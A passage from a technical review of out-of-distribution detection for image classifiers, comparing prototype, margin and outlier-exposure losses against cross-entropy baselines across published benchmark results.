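Prototype Fusion is far better than softmax confidence at rejecting house numbers, but on the near-OOD pairs it is worse in three of four cases. Gul and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, the AUROC rose from 74.8% to 96.1% against textures but stayed at about 77.5% against photographs of places. This is probably because earlier layers respond to colours, edges and textures. House numbers differ from the known images in these, but an unknown kind of animal may not.

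Noh and colleagues found the same limit in a network trained on 30 ImageNet classes. To choose which layers to use, they tested each one on artificial outliers, made by rotating training images by 90 degrees. The last layer reached an AUROC above 80%, but the earlier layers were close to chance, so they used only the last layer.

Inner layers may be more useful against adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image so that the classifier mislabels it. An attacked picture of a dog still shows a dog, so it does not belong to an unknown class, but a good detector should still flag it. In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025) attach a small extra network to each of several inner layers of a trained classifier, whose own weights stay fixed. Each extra network compresses the layer's output to a unit-length vector and learns class prototypes from clean images only,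 using the ArcFace loss. An existing detector then uses these vectors instead of the original ones.

The researchers tested this on three image datasets, with three classifiers and against four attacks. They measured F1, which combines the share of attacked images that the detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. If half of the images are attacked, flagging everything gives an F1 of 67%. The table shows the average F1, in per cent, for the stronger setting of each attack. One detector uses nearest neighbours, and the other, Deep Neural Rejection (DNR), uses support vector machines, an older type of classifier.

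| Attack | Nearest neighbours | With ArcFace vectors | DNR | With ArcFace vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 77.8 | 83.0 | 69.3 | 84.6 |
| PGD | 87.7 | 93.3 | 78.8 | 95.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 80.9 | 85.8 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| AutoAttack | 78.1 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 86.0 |

The ArcFace vectors improved both detectors against every attack. However, Mizrahi and colleagues report each result at the threshold that gave the highest F1 for that attack, dataset and classifier. The attacked images therefore count as seen outliers, and the detectors would probably do worse on an unfamiliar attack. Mizrahi and colleagues also did not train the extra networks without a margin, so the improvement could come from the angular margin or simply from teaching the inner layers to separate the classes.

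## Do prototype and margin losses beat ordinary cross-entropy?

Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) found no general advantage for prototypes in a controlled comparison, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*. They trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary cross-entropy and with a prototype loss, five times each on three sets of known classes. They followed the protocol of OpenOOD, a public benchmark that fixes the datasets and reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. The table gives averages over the five runs, in per cent, with standard deviations for the AUROC.

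| Known classes | Loss | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 94.95 | 88.23 ± 0.42 | 90.98 ± 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Prototype | 95.06 | 87.87 ± 0.37 | 91.28 ± 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.10 | 80.94 ± 0.24 | 80.46 ± 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | Prototype | 78.18 | 79.95 ± 0.33 | 79.85 ± 1.42 |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.66 | 83.54 ± 0.19 | 91.16 ± 0.25 |
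| ImageNet-200 | Prototype | 86.07 | 80.78 ± 0.17 | 89.73 ± 0.23 |

On CIFAR-10, the differences between the losses were smaller than the spread between runs. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy was a point better at near-OOD detection, and the far-OOD difference was within the spread. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, cross-entropy was clearly better, by 2.8 points on near-OOD inputs and 1.4 on far-OOD inputs.

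Genç and colleagues also tried a triplet loss, which uses no prototypes and compares training images with each other. It had the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-10, at 88.85%, but on ImageNet-200 its near-OOD AUROC was 74.44% and its accuracy only 68%.

### The prototype loss in that comparison

The loss comes from the 2018 study by Yang and colleagues that told digits from photographs. Let D_k be the squared straight-line distance from an embedding to the prototype of class k. For an image of class y, the loss is

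L = −log [ exp(−γ D_y) / Σ_k exp(−γ D_k) ] + λ D_y

The first term is cross-entropy with distances in place of logits, where γ = 0.1 sets how sharply the probabilities respond to distance. The second, the centre term, pulls each embedding towards its own prototype.

As in CAC, the first term uses only differences between distances, so the centre term is what pulls in embeddings far from every prototype.

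Genç and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. They chose these values by accuracy on known classes, which is a fair way to avoid tuning on outliers. But the best setting for accuracy may not be the best for detection, and values this small give compactness little weight in the loss.

The choice of scores also limits what we can conclude from the result. Both kinds of network used either the highest softmax probability or the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when no class stands out. The prototype networks computed these probabilities from the distances to the prototypes, so an input far from every prototype could still get a confident score. In the digit experiment, Yang and colleagues rejected more photographs when they used the distance itself. Genç and colleagues say that they compare pairs of a loss and a score, and their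 prototype loss might have done better with another score.

The comparison is therefore evidence against only one plain prototype classifier. That classifier uses no cosine similarity or angular margin, so the comparison does not test ArcFace, CosFace or CIDER.

### Margin losses against softmax

An earlier study by Wahd compared margin losses with softmax on a ResNet-50, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. Wahd concludes that metric-learning losses do better than softmax, but the result with CIFAR-100 as the unknown inputs is less favourable to margin losses than that suggests. The table shows AUROC in per cent, including an average over the seven image datasets in the test. "Generated" means that the network also trained on artificial outliers.

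| Loss | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, generated | Seven datasets | Seven datasets, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 91.3 | 91.9 | 94.9 | 96.7 |
| SphereFace | 87.4 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 95.0 |
| CosFace | 84.4 | 90.2 | 92.4 | 95.6 |
| ArcFace | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.0 | 96.3 |
| AdaCos | 88.5 | 89.4 | 93.0 | 95.5 |
| Scaled cosine | 86.9 | 93.4 | 94.8 | 97.8 |

SphereFace, CosFace, ArcFace and AdaCos all score below softmax in every column. They did better on some individual datasets, such as cropped photographs of scenes, but their one large advantage was on random noise. Without generated outliers, softmax had an AUROC of 83.7% against Gaussian noise, while each of the four reached at least 99.9%. Including the two noise datasets in the average puts all four ahead of softmax, at 93.7% to 94.6% compared with 93.3%, but better results on noise are of little use in a detector meant for unfamiliar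 objects.

Wahd generated the outliers with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step. The model was trained to produce CIFAR-10 images from a class label, a list with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other. Wahd then entered a list with two 1s, for example for airplane and automobile, and got images with features of both. The classifier was trained to make low-confidence predictions on these images. All the training outliers came from this model of the known classes, so none came from the test datasets.

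The mixed images raised the average for every loss, and ArcFace gained the most, at 4.4 points. The scaled cosine, the normalised softmax with a learned scale and no margin, achieved the best result with them. But its improvement is hard to interpret because its accuracy on known classes also rose, from 92.3% to 96.8%, while the other networks were already at about 96% or 97%.

Wahd's only baseline without a cosine loss was softmax training, scored by the highest probability. Wahd describes the energy score, which is computed from all the logits, and the Mahalanobis distance, but tests neither and reports no spread between runs. The baseline that beat the margin losses on images was therefore weak, and a stronger score might well have widened its lead. As in the study by Genç and colleagues, the loss and the score changed together, so the result does not show how ArcFace would perform with,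 for example, a nearest-neighbour score.

### Does detection simply follow accuracy?

Another possible explanation for many reported gains is that the new loss came with better training, which made the network a better classifier and therefore a better detector. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained several methods on the usual small open-set benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC.

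They then improved the training of an ordinary classifier by using 600 epochs (passes through the data), stronger augmentation (random changes to the training images) and label smoothing, which moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the others. They also replaced the highest probability with the largest logit, which keeps information about the length of the embedding.

Their main competing method was ARPL, which learns a "reciprocal point" for each class to represent everything outside that class. An image far from a class's reciprocal point probably belongs to that class. The version in the table also trains on generated outliers. Figures are AUROC in per cent.

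| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, older published result | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| ARPL, published result | 91.0 | 78.2 |
| Cross-entropy, better training | 90.1 | 82.7 |
| Cross-entropy, better training and largest logit | 93.6 | 83.0 |
| ARPL, better training | 93.9 | 82.5 |

In its published results, ARPL beat cross-entropy by 20.5 points on TinyImageNet. When both were trained better and cross-entropy used the largest logit as its score, ARPL was half a point behind. Over six benchmarks, the two differed by 0.03 points on average. CAC, which uses fixed class centres, reached 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and 77.2% on TinyImageNet. Both results are below those of the better-trained cross-entropy classifier, although the splits into known and unknown classes may not be identical.

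Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain why a more accurate classifier should be better at detecting unknown inputs. A classifier trained with cross-entropy on unlimited data would give calibrated probabilities, and a more accurate classifier should be closer to that ideal, so its low confidence should be a more reliable warning. I don't think this argument is sufficient, because calibration concerns inputs from the known classes, and a perfectly calibrated classifier can still be confident about an input from an unknown class.

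A more direct link follows from how AUROC is computed. Let a be the share of ID test images that the network labels correctly. The AUROC then splits into two parts:

AUROC = a A_right + (1 − a) A_wrong

A_right compares outliers only with ID images that the network classifies correctly, and A_wrong compares them only with those it misclassifies. Misclassified images tend to get low confidence, as outliers do, so A_wrong is usually lower. A more accurate network misclassifies fewer images, so its overall AUROC rises even if it gives outliers the same scores as before.

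### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured both parts. They ran 21 detectors, none of which needs retraining, on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, and tested them against eight outlier datasets. For softmax confidence, A_right averaged 90.7% and A_wrong 67.7%. At those values, raising accuracy from 75% to 80% adds about 1.2 points of AUROC. For the nearest-neighbour score, the averages were 89.1% and 84.0%, so the same rise adds only 0.3 points.

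This effect is too small to explain cross-entropy's 25-point gain on TinyImageNet. At the averages for softmax confidence, raising accuracy from 0% to 100% would add only 23 points. Better training must also have changed how the network embeds or scores unknown images.

Across the 56 networks, accuracy was a poor predictor of detection performance, with a rank correlation of only 0.04 between accuracy and AUROC. Among networks with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level reached by the original ResNet-50 recipe, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08. Most networks in the lower range had undergone adversarial training, which reduces accuracy, so the trend there may partly reflect this unusual kind of training.

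Vaze and colleagues had already found a weaker correlation between accuracy and detection on ImageNet when they mixed architectures: 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. The correlation was almost perfect within the ResNet family, but those ResNets differed in size, whereas Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied the training. A larger network may improve both accuracy and detection, but a training recipe that improves accuracy does not necessarily improve detection. On CIFAR-100, for example, the prototype networks of Genç and colleagues were a point more accurate than the cross-entropy networks but a point worse at detecting near-OOD inputs.

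Some training recipes that raise accuracy harm detectors. One is mixup, which blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation of this kind compresses the embeddings and narrows the range of the largest logits, so known and unknown inputs overlap more. The harm depends on the detector. The combination of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone, and the type of outlier accounted for 34%.

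The study shows that a gain measured with one training recipe and one score may disappear with a different combination, though it was not designed to compare prototype or margin losses with cross-entropy.

### How much of SpHOR's gain comes from mixup and label smoothing?

*SpHOR* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2025) has the strongest recent result for class vectors on a sphere. The network first learns its embeddings and one prototype per class with the normalised softmax, at a scale of about 14 and without a margin. An extra term penalises the squared cosine between prototypes, which pushes them towards right angles. The second stage discards the prototypes, freezes the network and trains an ordinary linear classifier on its features. The main detector uses that classifier's largest logit as its score, so the prototypes influence the features but are not used to compute the score.

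The first stage also uses mixup and label smoothing. With 100 bird species and label smoothing of 0.3, the correct species gets a target of 0.7 and the other 99 share the remaining 0.3. Mixup blends images of two species and splits the target between them, which pulls the blended image's embedding between their prototypes.

Bahavan and colleagues tested SpHOR on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze and colleagues built from photographs of birds, cars and aircraft. Known and unknown classes are, for example, different species of bird, and the "hard" unknown classes share more visible features with the known ones. *Supplementary- SpHOR* gives the results for each dataset with and without mixup and label smoothing. The table shows averages over the three datasets for networks pretrained on ImageNet, using the largest logit as the score.

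| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, label smoothing | 84.9 | 84.1 | 74.8 |
| Cross-entropy, label smoothing and mixup | 87.0 | 86.9 | 78.6 |
| SpHOR, neither | 89.6 | 86.9 | 79.4 |
| SpHOR, label smoothing | 89.0 | 90.2 | 79.1 |
| SpHOR, mixup | 91.7 | 91.3 | 80.9 |
| SpHOR, both | 92.8 | 92.4 | 82.8 |

SpHOR leads the first row by 8.3 points on easy unknown classes and 8.0 on hard ones. Mixup and label smoothing together account for 5.4 of those points on easy classes and 3.4 on hard ones, or about two thirds and two fifths. When both methods use these techniques, SpHOR still leads by 5.4 and 4.2 points.

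These shares are approximate. The full method's averages are slightly higher in the main paper, at 93.0% and 83.2%, and its result on cars there is identical to the supplement's result for mixup alone.

Mixup and label smoothing seem to affect different properties of the embedding. On cars, mixup alone reduced the average cosine between an unknown image and its most similar known image from 0.78 to 0.69. But it also reduced the AUROC from embedding length alone from 84.2% to 72.5%, while adding label smoothing raised it to 90.4%. This fits Wang and colleagues' comparison of OOD and open-set methods, in which scores sensitive to feature length consistently did well on large datasets. Removing the term that spreads the prototypes had a much smaller effect, changing the average AUROC from 92.5% to 92.1% on easy classes and from 82.5% to 83.1% on hard ones.

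SpHOR's remaining lead depends on how good the cross-entropy baseline is. Bahavan and colleagues trained the pretrained baseline with a learning rate of 0.001, the value Vaze and colleagues had used, and SpHOR with 0.1. Their baseline also fell well short of the original figures:

| Dataset | Baseline, original (easy / hard) | Baseline, rerun | SpHOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.3 / 79.3 | 83.2 / 74.0 | 91.7 / 83.3 |
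| Aircraft | 90.7 / 82.3 | 85.2 / 73.7 | 91.5 / 81.1 |

Against the original baseline, SpHOR leads by about 3 to 4 points on birds, but on aircraft it scores 0.8 higher on the easy classes and 1.2 lower on the hard ones. The pretraining also differs. Vaze and colleagues pretrained on photographs of places, avoiding ImageNet because it contains some of the benchmark's classes. Bahavan and colleagues could not obtain that network and used ImageNet, so their pretraining data may have included some of the "unknown" birds and aircraft.

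They also trained without pretraining, which removes the overlap. SpHOR then beat the baseline by 19 points on easy bird classes, 87.5% against 68.4%. But the baseline labelled only 53% of known birds correctly, against 83% for SpHOR, so much of that lead may be because the baseline had not learned the task well.

### Why the original papers report larger gains

CIDER shows how much a result can change outside the paper that proposed it. In that paper, CIDER beat the nearest-neighbour method KNN+ by about three points of AUROC on CIFAR-100. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested it alongside about 40 other methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*. The table gives their AUROC figures, in per cent, for CIDER and for networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy and scored by softmax confidence or by nearest neighbours (KNN).

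| Known classes | Near: softmax | Near: CIDER | Far: softmax | Far: KNN | Far: CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 90.71 | 90.73 | 92.96 | 94.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 73.10 | 77.76 | 82.40 | 80.49 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 80.58 | 90.13 | 93.16 | 90.66 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.02 | 68.97 | 85.23 | 90.18 | 92.18 |

CIDER beat softmax confidence on far-OOD inputs every time, but on near-OOD inputs only on CIFAR-10. The choice of test sets therefore explains part of the difference, because testing only on far-OOD datasets leaves out the near-OOD cases where CIDER did worse. CIDER's main tests used house numbers, scenes and textures, and OpenOOD notes that most datasets in the literature belong in its far-OOD group.

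*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* shows the same pattern for a method that creates artificial outliers among the embeddings.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023) reports an FPR95 18.96 points lower than nearest neighbours, with plants and animals, scenes and textures as outliers. On ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues found that the method's AUROC was 1.3 points higher than that of nearest neighbours on far-OOD inputs and 2.2 points lower on near-OOD inputs.

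Some popular test sets are also too easy. The OpenOOD team excludes the resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet because their images contain obvious artefacts, which a detector can pick up without recognising anything about the objects. Wahd's seven image datasets include both resized versions.

A gain attributed to a new loss can come from the score used to detect outliers. On CIFAR-10, CIDER's near-OOD AUROC was 2.7 points above that of softmax confidence. But CIDER uses a nearest-neighbour score, and the ordinary cross-entropy network reached 90.64% with the same kind of score, almost exactly CIDER's result. On far-OOD inputs, the change of score accounts for 2.2 points of CIDER's 4.0-point gain. The choice of score can also make a baseline look worse. In the SpHOR study, the cross-entropy network with mixup had an AUROC of 87.3% on easy car classes when scored by the largest logit and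 72.8% when scored by nearest neighbours.

Differences in training can have even larger effects. On TinyImageNet, SpHOR's 84.1% is 26.4 points above the old cross-entropy result listed in its paper, but only 1.1 points above the improved one, which came from a network trained for 600 epochs with better augmentation and label smoothing. SpHOR's first stage also lasts 600 epochs, while OpenOOD trains its cross-entropy networks on CIFAR for 100, so figures from the two settings are not comparable.

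The effect of a projection head could also be mistaken for an effect of the loss. A projection head is an extra layer between the features and the loss that is used only during training. On the Semantic Shift Benchmark, SpHOR's head turns 2,048 features into 1,024, and the detector uses the features from before the head. The cross-entropy baseline has no head. Bahavan and colleagues did not test cross-entropy with a head or SpHOR without one, so they cannot say how much the head contributed. Genç and colleagues, by contrast, applied their prototype loss to the same vectors they later scored.

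Neutral comparisons can also be unfair to a new method. Zhang and colleagues used each method's official settings where they could, but they tested CIDER on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, while its published result came from a ResNet-34. On ImageNet-200, CIDER's AUROC had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points across runs, compared with 0.1 for softmax confidence, which suggests the official settings did not suit it well there.

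## What does training on example outliers teach a detector?

A network trained only on known classes gets no direct signal about how to treat unknown inputs. Adding example outliers to the training data can provide one. The loss can train the network to give these outliers equal probabilities for all known classes, a separate label, an embedding with a small norm, or a low similarity to every prototype.

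### Equal probabilities for every class

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced the best-known version, outlier exposure. It uses ordinary cross-entropy for known inputs and gives outliers a target probability of 1/K for each of the K known classes:

L = −log p_y for an ID input of class y

L = −(λ/K) Σ_k log p_k for an outlier

The weight λ sets how much outliers count. The Entropic Open-Set loss of Dhamija and colleagues is the same formula with λ = 1.

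Suppose there are ten classes and the network gives an outlier 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others. With λ = 1, the loss is 4.15. Its minimum is log 10, or 2.30, which it reaches when every class gets 10%. The gradient with respect to each logit is p_k − 1/K, which is 0.81 for the favoured class and −0.09 for the rest, so training lowers the favoured class's logit and raises the other nine.

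Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so an outlier with ten logits of 8 minimises this loss as well as one with ten logits of 0. A detector that scores inputs by their largest logit could still accept the outlier with logits of 8.

### A separate class, or a shorter embedding

An older approach adds a "garbage" class for all the outliers, also called a background class. The network then has K + 1 outputs, and the loss for an outlier is

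L = −log p_{K+1}

Dhamija and colleagues object that this forces all outliers into one region of the embedding space, however different they are from each other.

They prefer to make the embeddings of outliers short. If the last layer has no biases, an embedding of length zero gives every class a logit of zero, which minimises the Entropic Open-Set loss. But so does a long embedding at right angles to all the weight vectors. The Objectosphere loss removes this second possibility by adding a term for length to the Entropic Open-Set loss L_E:

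L = L_E + λ max(ξ − ‖z‖, 0)² for an ID input

L = L_E + λ ‖z‖² for an outlier

Known inputs pay a penalty if their embeddings are shorter than ξ, and outliers pay one for any length above zero.

In a network trained on handwritten digits, the embeddings of known inputs were about 3 times as long as those of unknown inputs after ordinary training, 33 times as long with the Entropic Open-Set loss, and 35 times as long with the Objectosphere loss. The uniform target in the Entropic Open-Set loss had therefore already shortened the outliers' embeddings, and the explicit length penalty in the Objectosphere loss changed the ratio little. A cosine score ignores length, so it cannot use this difference.

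Dhamija and colleagues tested all these losses on unseen outliers. The digit networks used letters as training outliers. The CIFAR-10 networks used half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 as training outliers and the other half as test outliers. The table gives the percentage of known images that the system accepted and labelled correctly when its threshold accepted 1% of the test outliers.

| Known classes | Test outliers | Softmax | Garbage class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere |
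|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 7.8 | 75.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46.0 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 50.7 |

Training on Latin letters made the detector far better at rejecting Devanagari characters, so the benefit of example outliers can extend to kinds not seen in training. But the Entropic Open-Set loss made the CIFAR-10 network worse at rejecting house numbers. Multiplying the Objectosphere network's softmax score by the length of the embedding gave the best results on both CIFAR-10 tests, 43.3% and 54.5%.

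Training the digit classifier to reject letters also helped it reject photographs, but training it on photographs did not help with letters. Photographs look so unlike digits that the network can learn to reject them without learning the finer differences between digits and letters.

### Pushing outliers away from every prototype

Seifi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, in *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning*, adapt the idea to prototypes. They scale each embedding z and each prototype μ_k to length 1, so that their inner product is a cosine, and use two losses:

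L_in = −z · μ_y for an ID input of class y

L_out = (1/K) log Σ_k exp(z · μ_k / τ) for an outlier

The first pulls known images towards their own prototype. The second pushes outliers away from all prototypes, and most strongly from the nearest one.

Suppose an outlier has a cosine of 0.5 with each of three prototypes. The three classes get equal probabilities, so the Entropic Open-Set loss is already at its minimum and does not move the outlier. With τ = 0.1, the prototype loss L_out is 2.03, and it falls to 0.37 if the outlier becomes orthogonal to all three prototypes. Minimising L_out therefore lowers the highest cosine, which the detector uses as its score.

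The full loss also includes the supervised contrastive loss L_con on known images, and a term L_pair that pushes each outlier away from individual known images:

L = L_con + γ L_pair + α(L_in + L_out)

L_pair has the same form as L_out, except that it omits the factor 1/K, sums over the known images in the batch, and uses the vectors from a projection head. Seifi and colleagues set γ = 1 and α = 0.1.

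Most of the benefit came from L_pair, which compares outliers with images. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 14.46% without outliers, 12.45% with L_pair and 12.01% with both L_pair and L_out.

The training outliers were photographs of textures from the DTD dataset. Textures were also one of the ten test datasets, so they count as seen outliers and the other nine as unseen. The table shows FPR95 in per cent. Energy fine-tuning, a rival method in the table, computes a score from all the logits and trains the network to keep a gap between the scores of known inputs and those of outliers.

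| Known classes | Test outliers | No training outliers | Prototype version | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Textures (seen) | 14.1 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Nine other datasets | 14.5 | 12.8 | 27.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures (seen) | 66.1 | 51.2 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Nine other datasets | 54.2 | 50.9 | 56.0 |

The prototype version lowered FPR95 by 9.1 and 14.9 points on textures, but by only 1.7 and 3.3 points on the other datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, results got worse on three of the nine unseen datasets.

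Energy fine-tuning was the best method on textures and the worst on everything else. On cropped LSUN scenes, its FPR95 rose from 3.7% to 65.0% with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. The problem seems to come from combining it with this prototype network. When Seifi and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to an ordinary cross-entropy network, the average FPR95 on the nine unseen datasets improved from 22.8% to 17.6%.

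The CIFAR-100 results also can't be judged from the acceptance rates after training alone, because these don't show the effect of having seen textures. The prototype version accepted 51.2% of textures and 50.9% of the other outliers, but textures had been much harder to reject before the network trained on them.

### Three tests built from ImageNet

Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther separate seen from unseen outliers on a larger scale in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*. They divide ImageNet classes into three groups: known classes, which have labels; negative classes, which supply the outliers seen in training; and unknown classes, which supply the unseen outliers and appear only in the test. The dog test from the opening section is their protocol P1.

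| Protocol | Known classes | Negative classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 kinds of dog | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animals |
| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 animals, plants and objects | 97 of the same broad types | 164 of the same broad types |

Class similarity in the protocols is based on WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. The unknown classes are far from the known ones in P1, close to them in P3, and in between in P2.

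Bisgin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each protocol in three ways: on known classes only, with a garbage class, and with the Entropic Open-Set loss. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, using the highest softmax probability as the score. The last column gives the gain from the Entropic Open-Set loss over training on known classes only.

| Protocol | Test outliers | No training outliers | Garbage class | Entropic Open-Set | Gain |
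|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Negative | 78.1 | 95.7 | 99.3 | 21.2 |
| P1 | Unknown | 88.1 | 88.8 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| P2 | Negative | 70.2 | 86.5 | 91.8 | 21.6 |
| P2 | Unknown | 77.3 | 76.2 | 81.8 | 4.5 |
| P3 | Negative | 73.6 | 83.9 | 91.2 | 17.6 |
| P3 | Unknown | 80.1 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 3.3 |

The Entropic Open-Set loss helped on both negative and unknown classes in every protocol, but the gain on negative classes was about 2.5 to 5.3 times as large. The garbage class helped only on negative classes. Its effect on unknown classes was about a point or less in either direction, and the study doesn't report how much results varied between runs.

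### Why the final scores understate the difference

In P1, the network trained with the Entropic Open-Set loss reached 99.3% on negative classes and 96.6% on unknown ones. From these figures alone, seeing the other animals in training seems to add 2.7 points.

This comparison doesn't account for the difference between the two groups before training on outliers. Palechor and colleagues chose negative classes close to the known ones because earlier work had found that distant negatives do not help. A fox looks more like a dog than a toaster does, so without training outliers the network did 10.0 points worse on negative classes than on unknown ones. With them, it did 2.7 points better on negative classes. The effect of exposure is the gain within each group, which was 21.2 points for negative classes and 8.5 for unknown ones, a difference of 12.7 points.

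| Negative AUROC minus unknown AUROC | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training outliers | −10.0 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| Entropic Open-Set loss | 2.7 | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| Change | 12.7 | 17.0 | 14.2 |

The final scores therefore understate the advantage of seen outliers by 10 points in P1 and 6.5 in P3. They also make the advantage look much smaller in P1 (2.7 points) than in P3 (7.7), although it is similar when measured by the change in score (12.7 and 14.2).

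In P3, Bisgin and colleagues regard the negative and unknown classes as about equally similar to the known ones. Yet the network trained without outliers scored 6.5 points lower on the negative classes than on the unknown ones. WordNet measures similarity of meaning, and Palechor and colleagues say it is unclear whether the classes also look alike. The starting difficulty of each group has to be measured with a network trained on neither.

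Comparing gains in AUROC can mislead because AUROC cannot exceed 100%, so a group that starts at 88% has less room to improve than one that starts at 78%. Exposure in P1 closed 97% of the remaining gap to 100% for negative classes and 71% for unknown ones. In P2 it closed 72% and 20%, and in P3 about 67% and 17%. By this measure, the benefit carried over well to the distant unknowns of P1 and poorly to the unknowns of P2 and P3.

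The seen and unseen outliers also come from different classes, so some of the difference in gains may be due to the classes themselves rather than their use in training. A stricter test would keep the test images the same and change only the outliers used in training.

### Does the score change the picture?

Bisgin and colleagues combined each network with four other scores: the largest logit, OpenMax, the Extreme Value Machine (EVM) and PROSER. EVM models the distances between embeddings of different classes. PROSER fine-tunes the network on artificial outliers made by mixing the features of two known classes. The table shows how many points of AUROC each score gained when the network was trained with the Entropic Open-Set loss instead of on known classes only.

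| Score | P1 negative / unknown | P2 negative / unknown | P3 negative / unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 21.2 / 8.5 | 21.6 / 4.5 | 17.6 / 3.3 |
| Largest logit | 13.7 / 1.0 | 19.3 / −2.3 | 19.4 / −0.2 |
| OpenMax | 9.8 / 3.4 | 18.2 / 6.8 | 8.9 / 0.4 |
| EVM | 4.1 / 0.3 | 9.0 / −2.8 | 9.4 / 1.3 |
| PROSER | 13.1 / 7.9 | 13.2 / 3.2 | 13.5 / 3.6 |

Detection of negative classes improved more than detection of unknown classes in all 15 comparisons. With the largest logit as the score, detection of unknown classes barely improved or got worse, because this score already did well on them without training outliers. In P1, it reached 96.9% on unknown classes without any, slightly more than the softmax score reached with the Entropic Open-Set loss. In P2, the largest logit on a network trained without outliers had an AUROC of 85.2% on unknown classes, the best of all 15 combinations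 of training and score.

A better score may therefore provide much of what exposure adds on unseen outliers, without extra training data. The advantage depends on the measure, however. When the threshold accepts 10% of unknown images in P2, that same combination accepts and correctly labels 50.1% of known images, compared with 50.2% for PROSER with the Entropic Open-Set loss. In P1, when the threshold accepts 1% of unknown images, OpenMax with the Entropic Open-Set loss is clearly ahead, at 58.6% against 50.3% for the largest logit without training outliers.

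The comparison with the Entropic Open-Set loss is unfair to the garbage class, which looks poor in these results. Bisgin and colleagues weighted the garbage class so that its images together count as much as those of one known class. In P1 this gives the outliers 1/117 of the total weight, less than 1%, whereas the Entropic Open-Set loss counts every image equally, and outliers make up 37% of the training images. Palechor and colleagues suspect that their balancing was too drastic.

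The larger weight slightly reduces accuracy on known classes. The Entropic Open-Set loss lowered it from 68.3% to 66.4% in P2 and from 77.7% to 76.3% in P3, where the negative classes closely resemble the known ones.

### Training outliers help most when they resemble the test outliers

Training on outlier photographs did not help detectors reject letters, which suggests that similarity between training and test outliers matters. Wang and colleagues tested this by training networks on CIFAR-10, or on some of its classes, with two collections of outliers. One was 300,000 random images that researchers often use for outlier exposure, and the other was YFCC15M, which has about 15 million photographs. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, with the largest logit as the score.

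| Test outliers | No training outliers | 300,000 random images | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (Places365) | 91.6 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| Textures | 91.5 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| House numbers | 94.5 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Scenes (LSUN, resized) | 96.1 | 98.5 | 94.5 |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 95.5 | 98.6 | 94.6 |
| Four unknown CIFAR-10 classes | 92.5 | 96.3 | 90.4 |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 91.8 | 98.7 | 89.3 |

Training on YFCC15M worked better for Places365 and textures, but in the last four rows it gave worse results than training without outliers. The test images are the same in every column, so this is good evidence that the choice of training outliers determines which test sets benefit. It also shows that a larger collection is not always better.

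Wang and colleagues also measured how far test outliers lie from the training outliers. They scaled the embeddings to length 1 and averaged the distance from each test outlier to its nearest neighbours among the training outliers. Detection got worse as this distance grew, and a second measure, which compares the two sets as whole distributions, gave the same result.

They then looked up the nearest neighbours of individual test outliers. These were training outliers on the small benchmarks, but not consistently on the large ones. A weakness of this lookup is that it used networks already trained with outlier exposure. Such a network may place a test image near the training outliers only because it has learned to treat the image as an outlier.

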